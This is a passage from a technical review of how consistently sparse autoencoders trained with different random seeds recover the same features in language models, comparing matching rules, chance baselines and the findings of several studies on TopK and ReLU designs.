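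The matching rule can greatly change the reported share. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, with three seeds per setting, and computed several scores for the same dictionaries. The table shows three of their six settings. In a "tied" start, the decoder begins as a copy of the encoder. The weight penalty is a loss term that discourages large weights.

| Setting | Mean maximum cosine | Nearest neighbour above 0.7 | Shared under the stricter rule |
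|---|---|---|---|
| Tied start, no weight penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied start, weight penalty | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied start, weight penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

Each setting comes first on one of the three scores. The mean can be high when most pairs are moderately similar and few are close, as in the middle row. In the top row, almost half the latents had a near neighbour by decoder direction, but hardly any passed the stricter rule. A claim that two dictionaries share 48% of their features is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

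Changing the threshold has a more predictable effect. In the three-latent example, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the one-to-one share from two thirds to one third, while the nearest-neighbour share stays at two thirds. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold across several SAE designs, the share of features that recurred in nearly every run fell and the share that recurred in almost none rose, but the designs' ranking stayed the same. Comparing designs is therefore safer than relying on any single percentage, provided researchers use the same rule for all of them.

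### How similar a match would be by chance

In two dimensions, a quarter of all directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 with any given one. In high dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Jedryszek and Crook give the expected absolute cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions as approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is about 0.035 for $d = 512$. The best of many candidates is well above that: with 32,768 random directions to choose from in 512 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.18.

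Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives the chance level of the mean maximum cosine from the distribution of the largest value among many random cosines. The predictions came within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In one small network with 128-dimensional activations, Liu found that the score for TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. An early experiment, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, also used 128-dimensional activations. The best similarities for individual latents formed two groups, and the lower group, at 0.25 to 0.4, was about where random directions would fall.

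So a mean of 0.3 can indicate partial agreement in a large network and none in a small one. Dividing the score by the chance level helps but doesn't make networks of different sizes fully comparable. If chance gives 0.30, two identical dictionaries, which score 1, reach only 3.3 times chance, whereas Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations.

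Two SAEs can both reconstruct well and still agree only at about chance level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs with limited training whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, although the similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance.

The share of latents matched at a similarity threshold of 0.7 is much less affected by this problem, because evenly scattered directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity that high. But the latents in real dictionaries are not evenly scattered, and unrelated ones can be more alike than random directions, particularly if the activations share a large common component. For the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, with 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, random directions would give a best match of about 0.15, whereas the pairs on which their encoder and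 decoder matchings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33. Random directions therefore give only a lower bound on the similarity that unrelated latents can reach by chance.

### The reappearance rate

A comparison of two dictionaries gives a yes or no for each latent, and that answer depends on the second run as well as the first. Gerasimov and colleagues get a graded answer by training $N$ further SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. For latent $i$ of the original run, numbered 0, the reappearance rate is

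$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ contains at least one latent whose cosine similarity with the original reaches the threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 76 of 95 further runs has a rate of 0.8. Averaging the rate over all latents in the original dictionary gives the usual overlap figure, which is the average share of those latents that recur in another run.

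In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 further runs with $\theta = 0.7$. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (no more than four). Few projects can do that many runs, but a small $N$ gives rough estimates. A feature with an even chance of recurring will turn up in all of four further runs about 6% of the time and so look perfectly stable. With 95 runs, the standard error for such a feature is about five percentage points. Averages over a whole dictionary need far fewer runs because they pool thousands of latents. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a steady mean score.

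A high rate does not guarantee that the counterparts are similar to one another. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with the original, the cosine between them can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02, making them nearly perpendicular. The rate therefore measures similarity to one chosen run rather than similarity among all the runs.

### Matching by activation

Researchers can also ignore directions and ask whether two latents fire on the same inputs. They run both SAEs on the same text and compute the Pearson correlation between the latents' activations, where $z_i^A(t)$ is the activation of latent $i$ in A on input $t$ and a bar marks an average over inputs:

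$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \left(z_i^A(t) - \bar{z}_i^A\right)\left(z_j^B(t) - \bar{z}_j^B\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(z_i^A(t) - \bar{z}_i^A\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \left(z_j^B(t) - \bar{z}_j^B\right)^2}}$$

These correlations can replace the cosines in either matching rule. Peng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for both measures when they looked for latents of a small SAE in five wider ones. For one network, 72.6% of the latents had a match in all five by direction, but 59.7% did by activation. For another, the figures were 69.4% and 66.4%.

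The two measures can differ because a decoder direction determines what a latent adds when it fires, but not when it fires. Li shows this with another altered copy of an SAE, which keeps the decoder directions in place but reassigns the encoder rows to different latents. Matching on decoder directions alone would show perfect agreement, because every latent in the copy has a decoder cosine of 1 with its original, even though it may fire on quite different inputs. The stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose would detect the change because it also compares encoder rows. But encoder rows don't fully determine when a latent fires, which also depends on biases and, in a TopK SAE, on the scores of all the other latents.

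Li's formula for comparing what two latents contribute at a layer puts these pieces together. Take the squared difference between the vectors that the two latents add, summed over many inputs, and divide it by the squared size of what the first latent adds. With decoder directions of length one, the result is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,a$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $a$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The result is zero only if all three equal 1. Two latents with identical directions and equal strength but an activation cosine of 0.5 give a value of 1, so the difference between their contributions is as large as the first contribution itself. Two latents that fire identically but have a decoder cosine of 0.7 give 0.6. The usual threshold therefore accepts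 pairs that add noticeably different vectors even when their timing is perfect.

Using artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that an SAE can recover the features' directions more accurately than their activations. A ReLU SAE with about 3,000 latents recovered the true directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When they kept the directions and replaced the encoder's activations with values optimised separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. Most of the error in the activations therefore came from the encoder, and comparing only decoder directions would miss it.

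Activation matching requires running the network on a large amount of text. The result depends on which text is used, and a latent that fires only a handful of times gives a noisy correlation. The chance level also differs from that for directions. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares dictionaries from different seeds for a model of patient records. The mean cosine of matched latents was 0.735 for decoder directions and 0.731 for activations over time, but with randomly drawn candidates the scores were 0.029 and 0.398. The random score is probably so much higher for activations because they are never negative, so two unrelated activation patterns can still have a clearly positive cosine. Comparing against 0.029 also slightly exaggerates how well the directions match, because the random candidates were not the most similar ones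 available.

Activations may be the only sensible basis for matching latents from different layers, because the same direction need not mean the same thing in both layers. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. They look up the network's activation vectors for both sets of tokens in a single layer, which puts the two latents in the same space. The distance between the latents is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Two latents can be close even if their strongest tokens differ, as long as the network represents those tokens similarly.

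## How much dictionaries agree when only the seed differs

Training a dictionary twice, changing only the starting weights, is the most direct test of how much it depends on the training run. Paulo and Belrose did this and found that fewer than half of the latents in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. Song and colleagues reported much higher agreement, using a different measure and settings chosen for consistency. The two groups also disagree about whether TopK or ReLU SAEs give more repeatable dictionaries.

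### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from the sixth feed-forward block of the language model Pythia 160M. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which counts a latent as shared only if its encoder row and decoder direction both match it to the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

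For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 50 times larger, the figure was 30%. Those SAEs were also four times as wide and trained on different text, so any of these differences could have contributed to the drop from 42%.

Neither percentage is very exact. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, describes what looks like the same Pythia experiment, with the same block, width, amount of text and matching rule. The post reports an overlap of 53%, and the later paper does not explain the change to 42%. The post's reason for the 0.7 cutoff is that it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

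Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. The share of a dictionary's latents with no counterpart fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine, where a match in any of the other eight counted. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each further run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Instead, the runs mostly found the same latents again. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that keeps falling, and they conclude that some latents will never have a counterpart. That conclusion extrapolates from results with two to nine SAEs, but the unmatched share was certainly falling slowly.

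### What raises and lowers the overlap

Wider SAEs agreed less. At 131,000 latents on Pythia, EleutherAI found that more than 30% of latents failed even a much weaker test, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings gave each latent the same partner, however dissimilar the two latents were. The team could not test wider dictionaries, because matching at this width already took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

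Overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose let more latents fire at each token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M. They trained SAEs with three seeds at each value of $k$, the number of latents that fire per token. They then counted the latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its nearest neighbour in each of the other two runs. The share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

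Dead latents, which have stopped firing, explain only part of the collapse. They made up 69% of the dictionary at $k = 256$ and under 2% at the smaller values, but when Lim and colleagues counted only latents that fired at least 100 times in the test text, the share at $k = 256$ rose to just 16%. The activations had 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 directions at once is hardly sparse and has many more ways to build the same vector.

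Longer training raised the overlap. Among latents that matched in both of the other runs or in neither, Lim and colleagues found that at $k = 64$, 15% matched in both after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose to compare SAEs trained on little data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, for three language models. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, shared 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Their reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier, so a good reconstruction score does not mean that a dictionary's latents have stopped changing.

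The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may have started from the same random weights. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (latent 2782 with latent 2782, for instance), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the SAEs did share a start, their overlap is probably higher than separate seeds would give.

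The choice of layer mattered less. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across Pythia's middle layers and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, latents from feed-forward blocks overlapped more than latents from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but this was not the case in Pythia.

How often a latent fires is also somewhat related to whether it has a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose counted firings over 10 million tokens and found that the most active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, while the rarest had none. Between these extremes, a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents with counterparts in all eight. Song and colleagues report a smoother trend for a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, where the average similarity of matched pairs rose from 0.51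 for the rarest latents to 0.84 in the largest, middle group and 0.96 for the most frequent. However, the two extreme groups held only 127 and 33 of about 16,000 pairs.

Some of that smoothness may come from how Song and colleagues measure frequency. They assign each pair the lower of its two latents' firing rates. If a frequent latent has no real counterpart and the one-to-one matching pairs it with a leftover rare latent, the pair counts as rare. This would hide the frequent but unmatched latents that Paulo and Belrose observed.

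### Unmatched latents with good explanations

Paulo and Belrose tested whether unmatched latents are interpretable by having a language model write explanations for the latents of two SAEs. They scored each explanation by detection, using 100 passages in which the latent fired and 100 in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.72. Latents with counterparts in more runs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those that appeared in only one run also scored well, so discarding unmatched latents would lose some interpretable ones.

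One such latent fires, according to its explanation, on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, such as disclaimers, licensing terms and court documents. The explanation scored 0.91. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.27. The partner's explanation, about punctuation and short words that connect clauses, scored 0.46, no better than guessing. The two were probably paired only because one-to-one matching assigns every latent a partner.

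A well-tested latent for legal prose in the first SAE might have no close match in the second. Paulo and Belrose infer that any single SAE probably misses a number of interpretable features. A missing match is therefore poor evidence against a latent that has passed other tests. The second SAE may also still represent legal prose, but divide it among several latents.

### The case for demanding consistency

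In May 2025, Song and colleagues replied to the pessimism of Paulo and Belrose's January preprint. They argue that low agreement is largely a result of how researchers design and train SAEs, and that researchers should measure agreement as routinely as reconstruction. They score each pair of runs by its MCC, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions under the best one-to-one pairing.

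Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on the residual stream of two models, with 500 million tokens per run. They used 16,384 latents and three seeds for Pythia 160M, and 65,536 latents and two seeds for Gemma 2 2B. The table shows five of the designs. A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold for firing.

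| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A score of 0.82 is the average similarity of the best matches, not the share of latents that have a counterpart. Lim and colleagues report both figures for similar TopK SAEs. The average similarity was 0.79, but only 64% of latents had a counterpart in both other runs. The strict rule of Paulo and Belrose also compares encoder rows, which would probably reduce the share further. The results of 0.8 and 42% therefore conflict less than they seem to.

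Some of the gap is probably real, though. EleutherAI reported an average similarity of 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and much lower similarity for the other pairs, so the average over the whole dictionary must have been below 0.72. The comparison with Song and colleagues is approximate because EleutherAI averages encoder and decoder similarity. The Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues had half as many latents, which should raise agreement if the trend Paulo and Belrose found holds here too.

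Song and colleagues also selected for agreement, trying six sparsity settings for each design and reporting the one with the highest score. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. This is a reasonable way to show that high consistency is attainable, but it gives little evidence about an SAE whose $k$ someone chose for another reason. They warn that high consistency combined with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too small, so that the SAE finds the same incomplete set of features every time.

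They support their preference for TopK with a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ directions per vector, and that within each dictionary, different combinations of at most $k$ directions always give different vectors. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. A TopK SAE enforces the limit of $k$ exactly. On artificial data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and three directions active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63.

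SAEs on language models are far from meeting these conditions. They do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and the theorem requires a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, or about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents and $k = 20$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to hope that TopK SAEs will agree, but it does not predict how much.

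In another of their experiments on artificial data, they gave TopK SAEs 160 latents for data with only 80 true directions. The SAEs recovered the true directions well, with a score of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has more latents than it needs, it can learn several good approximations of one direction, and each run learns a different set. When the SAE had too few latents, 80 for 800 true directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Agreement can therefore be low whether the dictionaries have missed most of the true directions or found nearly all of them.

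### Whether TopK or ReLU SAEs agree more

Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier papers for the finding that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2: Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs had fewer latents than theirs and used the ReLU design. In their own comparison on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at matched sparsity.

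Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ranking in the GPT-2 experiments that accompany their 96-run study. Both SAEs had 16,384 latents and about the same number active per token, but 9.8% of features were unstable in the TopK SAE and 0.3% in the ReLU SAE, although the ReLU SAE reconstructed less well. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK first and ReLU last of all seven designs on both models. They also cite the 30% overlap on Llama as a result for standard (ReLU) SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, so any evidence it provides is against their ranking.

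Width does not explain the conflict, because the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues and the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues both had 16,384 latents. It is also a doubtful explanation for the early figure of over 90%. The SAEs of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and in the standard one that they analysed in detail about 26,000 were still firing after training, not far below the 32,768 latents that Paulo and Belrose used. The measure may have contributed more, since Braun and colleagues used the mean maximum cosine, which compares only decoder directions and lets several latents have the same partner.

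A ReLU isn't enough to guarantee agreement either. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which learn to preserve the network's output instead of reconstructing its activations. These had the same ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty as their standard SAEs, but their features were not robust across seeds. In the published version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs may be less stable because TopK is discontinuous, so a small change in the input can switch a latent on or off. That may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent.

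Dead latents are a better candidate explanation for the ReLU SAE's lower agreement. Training data does little to shape the direction of a latent that never fires, so that direction should bear little relation to any direction in another run. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAE on Pythia had many more latents in the lowest frequency range than their TopK SAE, and that these added almost nothing to its score. They do not give the number of dead latents, but if live ReLU latents agreed as well as TopK latents, at 0.82, and dead ones at about 0.1, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47.

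In one of Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, 81% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs with a similarity of 0.7 or more. Its average best similarity was therefore at least 0.54 (0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7), even if every other match scored zero. That is above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues found, so the choice of score cannot fully explain the difference between the two groups' ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that gives dead latents a chance to revive, which may be one reason their features recurred so often.

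The groups also made different comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, while Song and colleagues compared the most consistent setting of each design. The network also matters. The JumpReLU score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, although the width and settings changed too. Ghosh and colleagues found more overlap for ReLU than for BatchTopK on Gemma (47% against 29% at 50 million tokens). But one of their ReLU SAEs had about 1,300 active latents per token, while their BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160, so it is unclear whether they compared the designs at similar sparsity.

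ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds probably agree more than TopK SAEs do when both are equally sparse and few latents are dead. The two studies that matched sparsity both support this, though both used GPT-2 for the comparison. The higher agreement seems to come with somewhat worse reconstruction, and a ReLU SAE with many dead latents can easily lose the advantage.

### What counts as an independent run

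Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data in the same order across runs. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match, though they did not test a different order. Two laboratories training on the same text in different orders might therefore agree less than the published figures suggest. A shared order cannot explain why researchers rank TopK and ReLU differently, since Song and colleagues also say that their runs differed only in starting weights.

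Some SAEs even share their starting weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another group had used the collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the good results probably depended on the shared seed. A latent that starts with the same weights in two SAEs is more likely to end up similar in both. Researchers who cross-check a finding with a second downloaded SAE therefore need to know how its developers set the starting weights.

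### Two readings of the disagreement

Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence that there is no unique list of features for an SAE to find. They call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and describe feature discovery as a search for useful categories of activations, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be good. Leask and colleagues reach a similar position after finding that latents in a large SAE often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. They suggest that researchers choose an SAE's size to suit the task.

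Song and colleagues consider inconsistency a fault that better practice can reduce. If each new SAE has different latents, researchers have to repeat the work of explaining them. Researchers who steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assume that the latents they target are well defined. When an SAE's training data are private, outsiders cannot check an explanation against the text, so recurrence across runs is one of the few reasons they have to trust it. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on real data is unlikely and that exploring a single dictionary is worthwhile. They want measured agreement before anyone relies on a latent for a claim about causes or safety.

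In practice the two positions are compatible. Barez and colleagues advise researchers both to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. The positions differ mainly on how much of the inconsistency better training could remove. Some of it depends on choices researchers control, such as $k$ and training length. But on artificial data with spare latents, two runs can disagree even after each has recovered nearly everything, and better training may then remove little of the disagreement.

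A narrow SAE with few active latents may agree well with repeats trained from other seeds because it leaves out the features that are hardest to recover consistently. Switching to such an SAE gives a more repeatable dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the legal-prose latent in the wider one was a real finding.

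## Which features recur and which do not

An overlap figure for two dictionaries is an average over features that recur at very different rates. In their 96-run study, Gerasimov and colleagues found a large group of features that recurs in nearly every run and a smaller group that recurs in almost none. The two groups respond to different kinds of text, and the network's predictions depend much more on the first group. The second group is still more than noise, because its directions change from run to run but seem to occupy much the same region of activation space each time.

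### How the reappearance rates are distributed

All 96 dictionaries came from TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which 64 fire at each token. Each SAE was trained on residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, over a billion tokens. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so a typical pair of dictionaries shares about three quarters of its features. That is well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported for Pythia 160M, but their matching rule was stricter.

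At these settings, 52.2% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the other runs) and 9.8% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). Since the overall mean is 0.75, the remaining 38% must have an average rate of a little over 0.6. Another table in the study lists 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same model, layer and width, which leaves almost half the features in between. Most of the study's comparisons are between stable and unstable features and omit this middle group.

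The share of unstable features varies with the layer and the model. In GPT-2 it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma 2 2B from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. The pattern across layers was less regular in Pythia 160M. In GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's dictionary.

### Spelling and phrases

Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they rarely reach the highest activations. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of what each feature responds to. The explanations of unstable features are mostly about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Those of stable features are more often about phrases, grammar or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring"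 appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%. Given 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

Some of this contrast may come from the explainer model, which could fall back on spelling when it finds no better pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to remove poor explanations from the word counts by requiring a detection score above 0.7. But they describe a test of 14 passages for each feature, 12 chosen for the feature's activation and 2 at random. An evaluator that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86 on such a test, so the cutoff would not exclude many bad explanations. Stable features did reach a perfect score 4.5 times as often, and a perfect score is harder to get by always giving the same answer.

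### What happens when features are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter. They picked $N$ stable features at random, set their activations to zero, and measured how much explained variance the SAE lost. They then fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. They did the same with $4N$ unstable features and repeated every draw ten times.

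The experiment removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for unstable features firing less often. This ratio more than compensates, since 4 × 0.18% is 0.72%, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Even so, removing the unstable features changed the explained variance only slightly and the predictions modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The comparison does not control for how strongly the features fire, so the weaker activations of unstable features may account for part of the difference.

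Random draws can also miss a few unstable features that have very large effects. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the network's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but not in two Gemma models.

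The cause is a few enormous activation values in the middle layers of the affected models, which put more than 93% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can represent this direction with one latent, or with several that each point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel. Each run finds a different set of such latents. Ablating one of them leaves the others' remaining parts uncancelled, which harms the network's predictions. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a latent's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction, and this caused 88–100% of the harm of ablating the whole latent. These latents therefore rank as important largely because of how the SAE divides up one direction.

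They make up only about 1% of the latents that fire. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. ReLU SAEs did not have this problem. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

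The two studies are compatible. A random draw from roughly 1,600 unstable features would contain few of these special latents. The dominant direction may also have been weaker in the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues used, since their SAEs explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2, while those of Delisle and Tan explained 99.6%. Stable features as a group probably carry most of what the network uses. But a researcher who picks the top few latents from an ablation ranking, a common way to choose what to study, may find that almost none of them recur.

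### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to predict from one run which features are stable, using six easily computed statistics for each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fires. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, a simple classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Firing frequency alone gave 61%, so rarity is a poor guide to whether an individual feature will recur.

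The best single statistic, at 82%, was a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which measures how crowded its surroundings are. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to allow more freedom in where each direction goes.

Crowding could produce false matches if an unrelated latent in the second run is close enough to pass the threshold. Comparing when the matched latents fire tests for this. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. For these features at least, the nearest direction in another run usually belongs to a latent that responds to the same tokens.

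A classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. It also worked on GPT-2, though somewhat less well, after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. Someone has to train several SAEs once to get the labels, but others can then estimate, without retraining, which of their latents are likely to recur.

### SAE designs, longer training and pooled dictionaries

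Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
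| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

SAEs that reconstruct better generally have more unstable features, but SAEs with similar reconstruction can differ in stability. The last JumpReLU SAE reconstructs as well as the TopK SAE with 80 active latents and has a third as many unstable features, though it uses slightly more latents per token. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs about as well as the sparsest TopK SAE and is much more stable.

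Longer training turned some middling features into stable ones but did not eliminate the group that almost never recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of the main TopK design from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising throughout, though more and more slowly.

They also tested whether they could build a good dictionary from recurring features alone. They went through the latents of several SAEs in order and added each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity to a latent already there was 0.7 or more. They estimated how often each pooled feature recurred, used the 16,384 most frequent ones as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and tuned it on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. On standard benchmarks, the average explanation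 score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and the accuracy of single latents as classifiers rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell on two tests that ablate latents to change what the network represents, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

A dictionary built from the rarest features in the pool did much worse, and after the same tuning it was still behind an SAE that had started from random weights. Every feature chosen for the successful dictionary started with a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or more, but tuning lowered the rate for some of them. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less repeatable directions can still help reconstruction.

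### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent can fail to recur because the other run has no latents in that part of activation space, or because it covers the same part with different directions. Suppose one run has three latents in a plane, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the latents recur. But both sets span the same plane, and either can reconstruct any vector in it. The first run reconstructs a vector of length 1 at 30° by activating its 0° latent at 1.15 and its 120° latent at 0.58, and the second does so by activating its 60° latent at 1.15 and its 300° latent at 0.58.

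Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the unstable features of GPT-2. They began by measuring how many dimensions the features occupy. Every group of directions has a set of singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the group extends along each of its main perpendicular axes. The effective rank turns them into a single number:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

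A group of features that extends equally along $m$ axes has an effective rank of $m$. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 500, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The unstable features therefore occupy fewer dimensions, though still about two-thirds of the total.

Next they tested whether the subspace carries over from one run to another. They took the $r$ main axes of the unstable features in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable features in run $s$ lies within the subspace those axes span:

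$$\text{transfer}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\lVert P_a d_i^{(s)} \right\rVert^2$$

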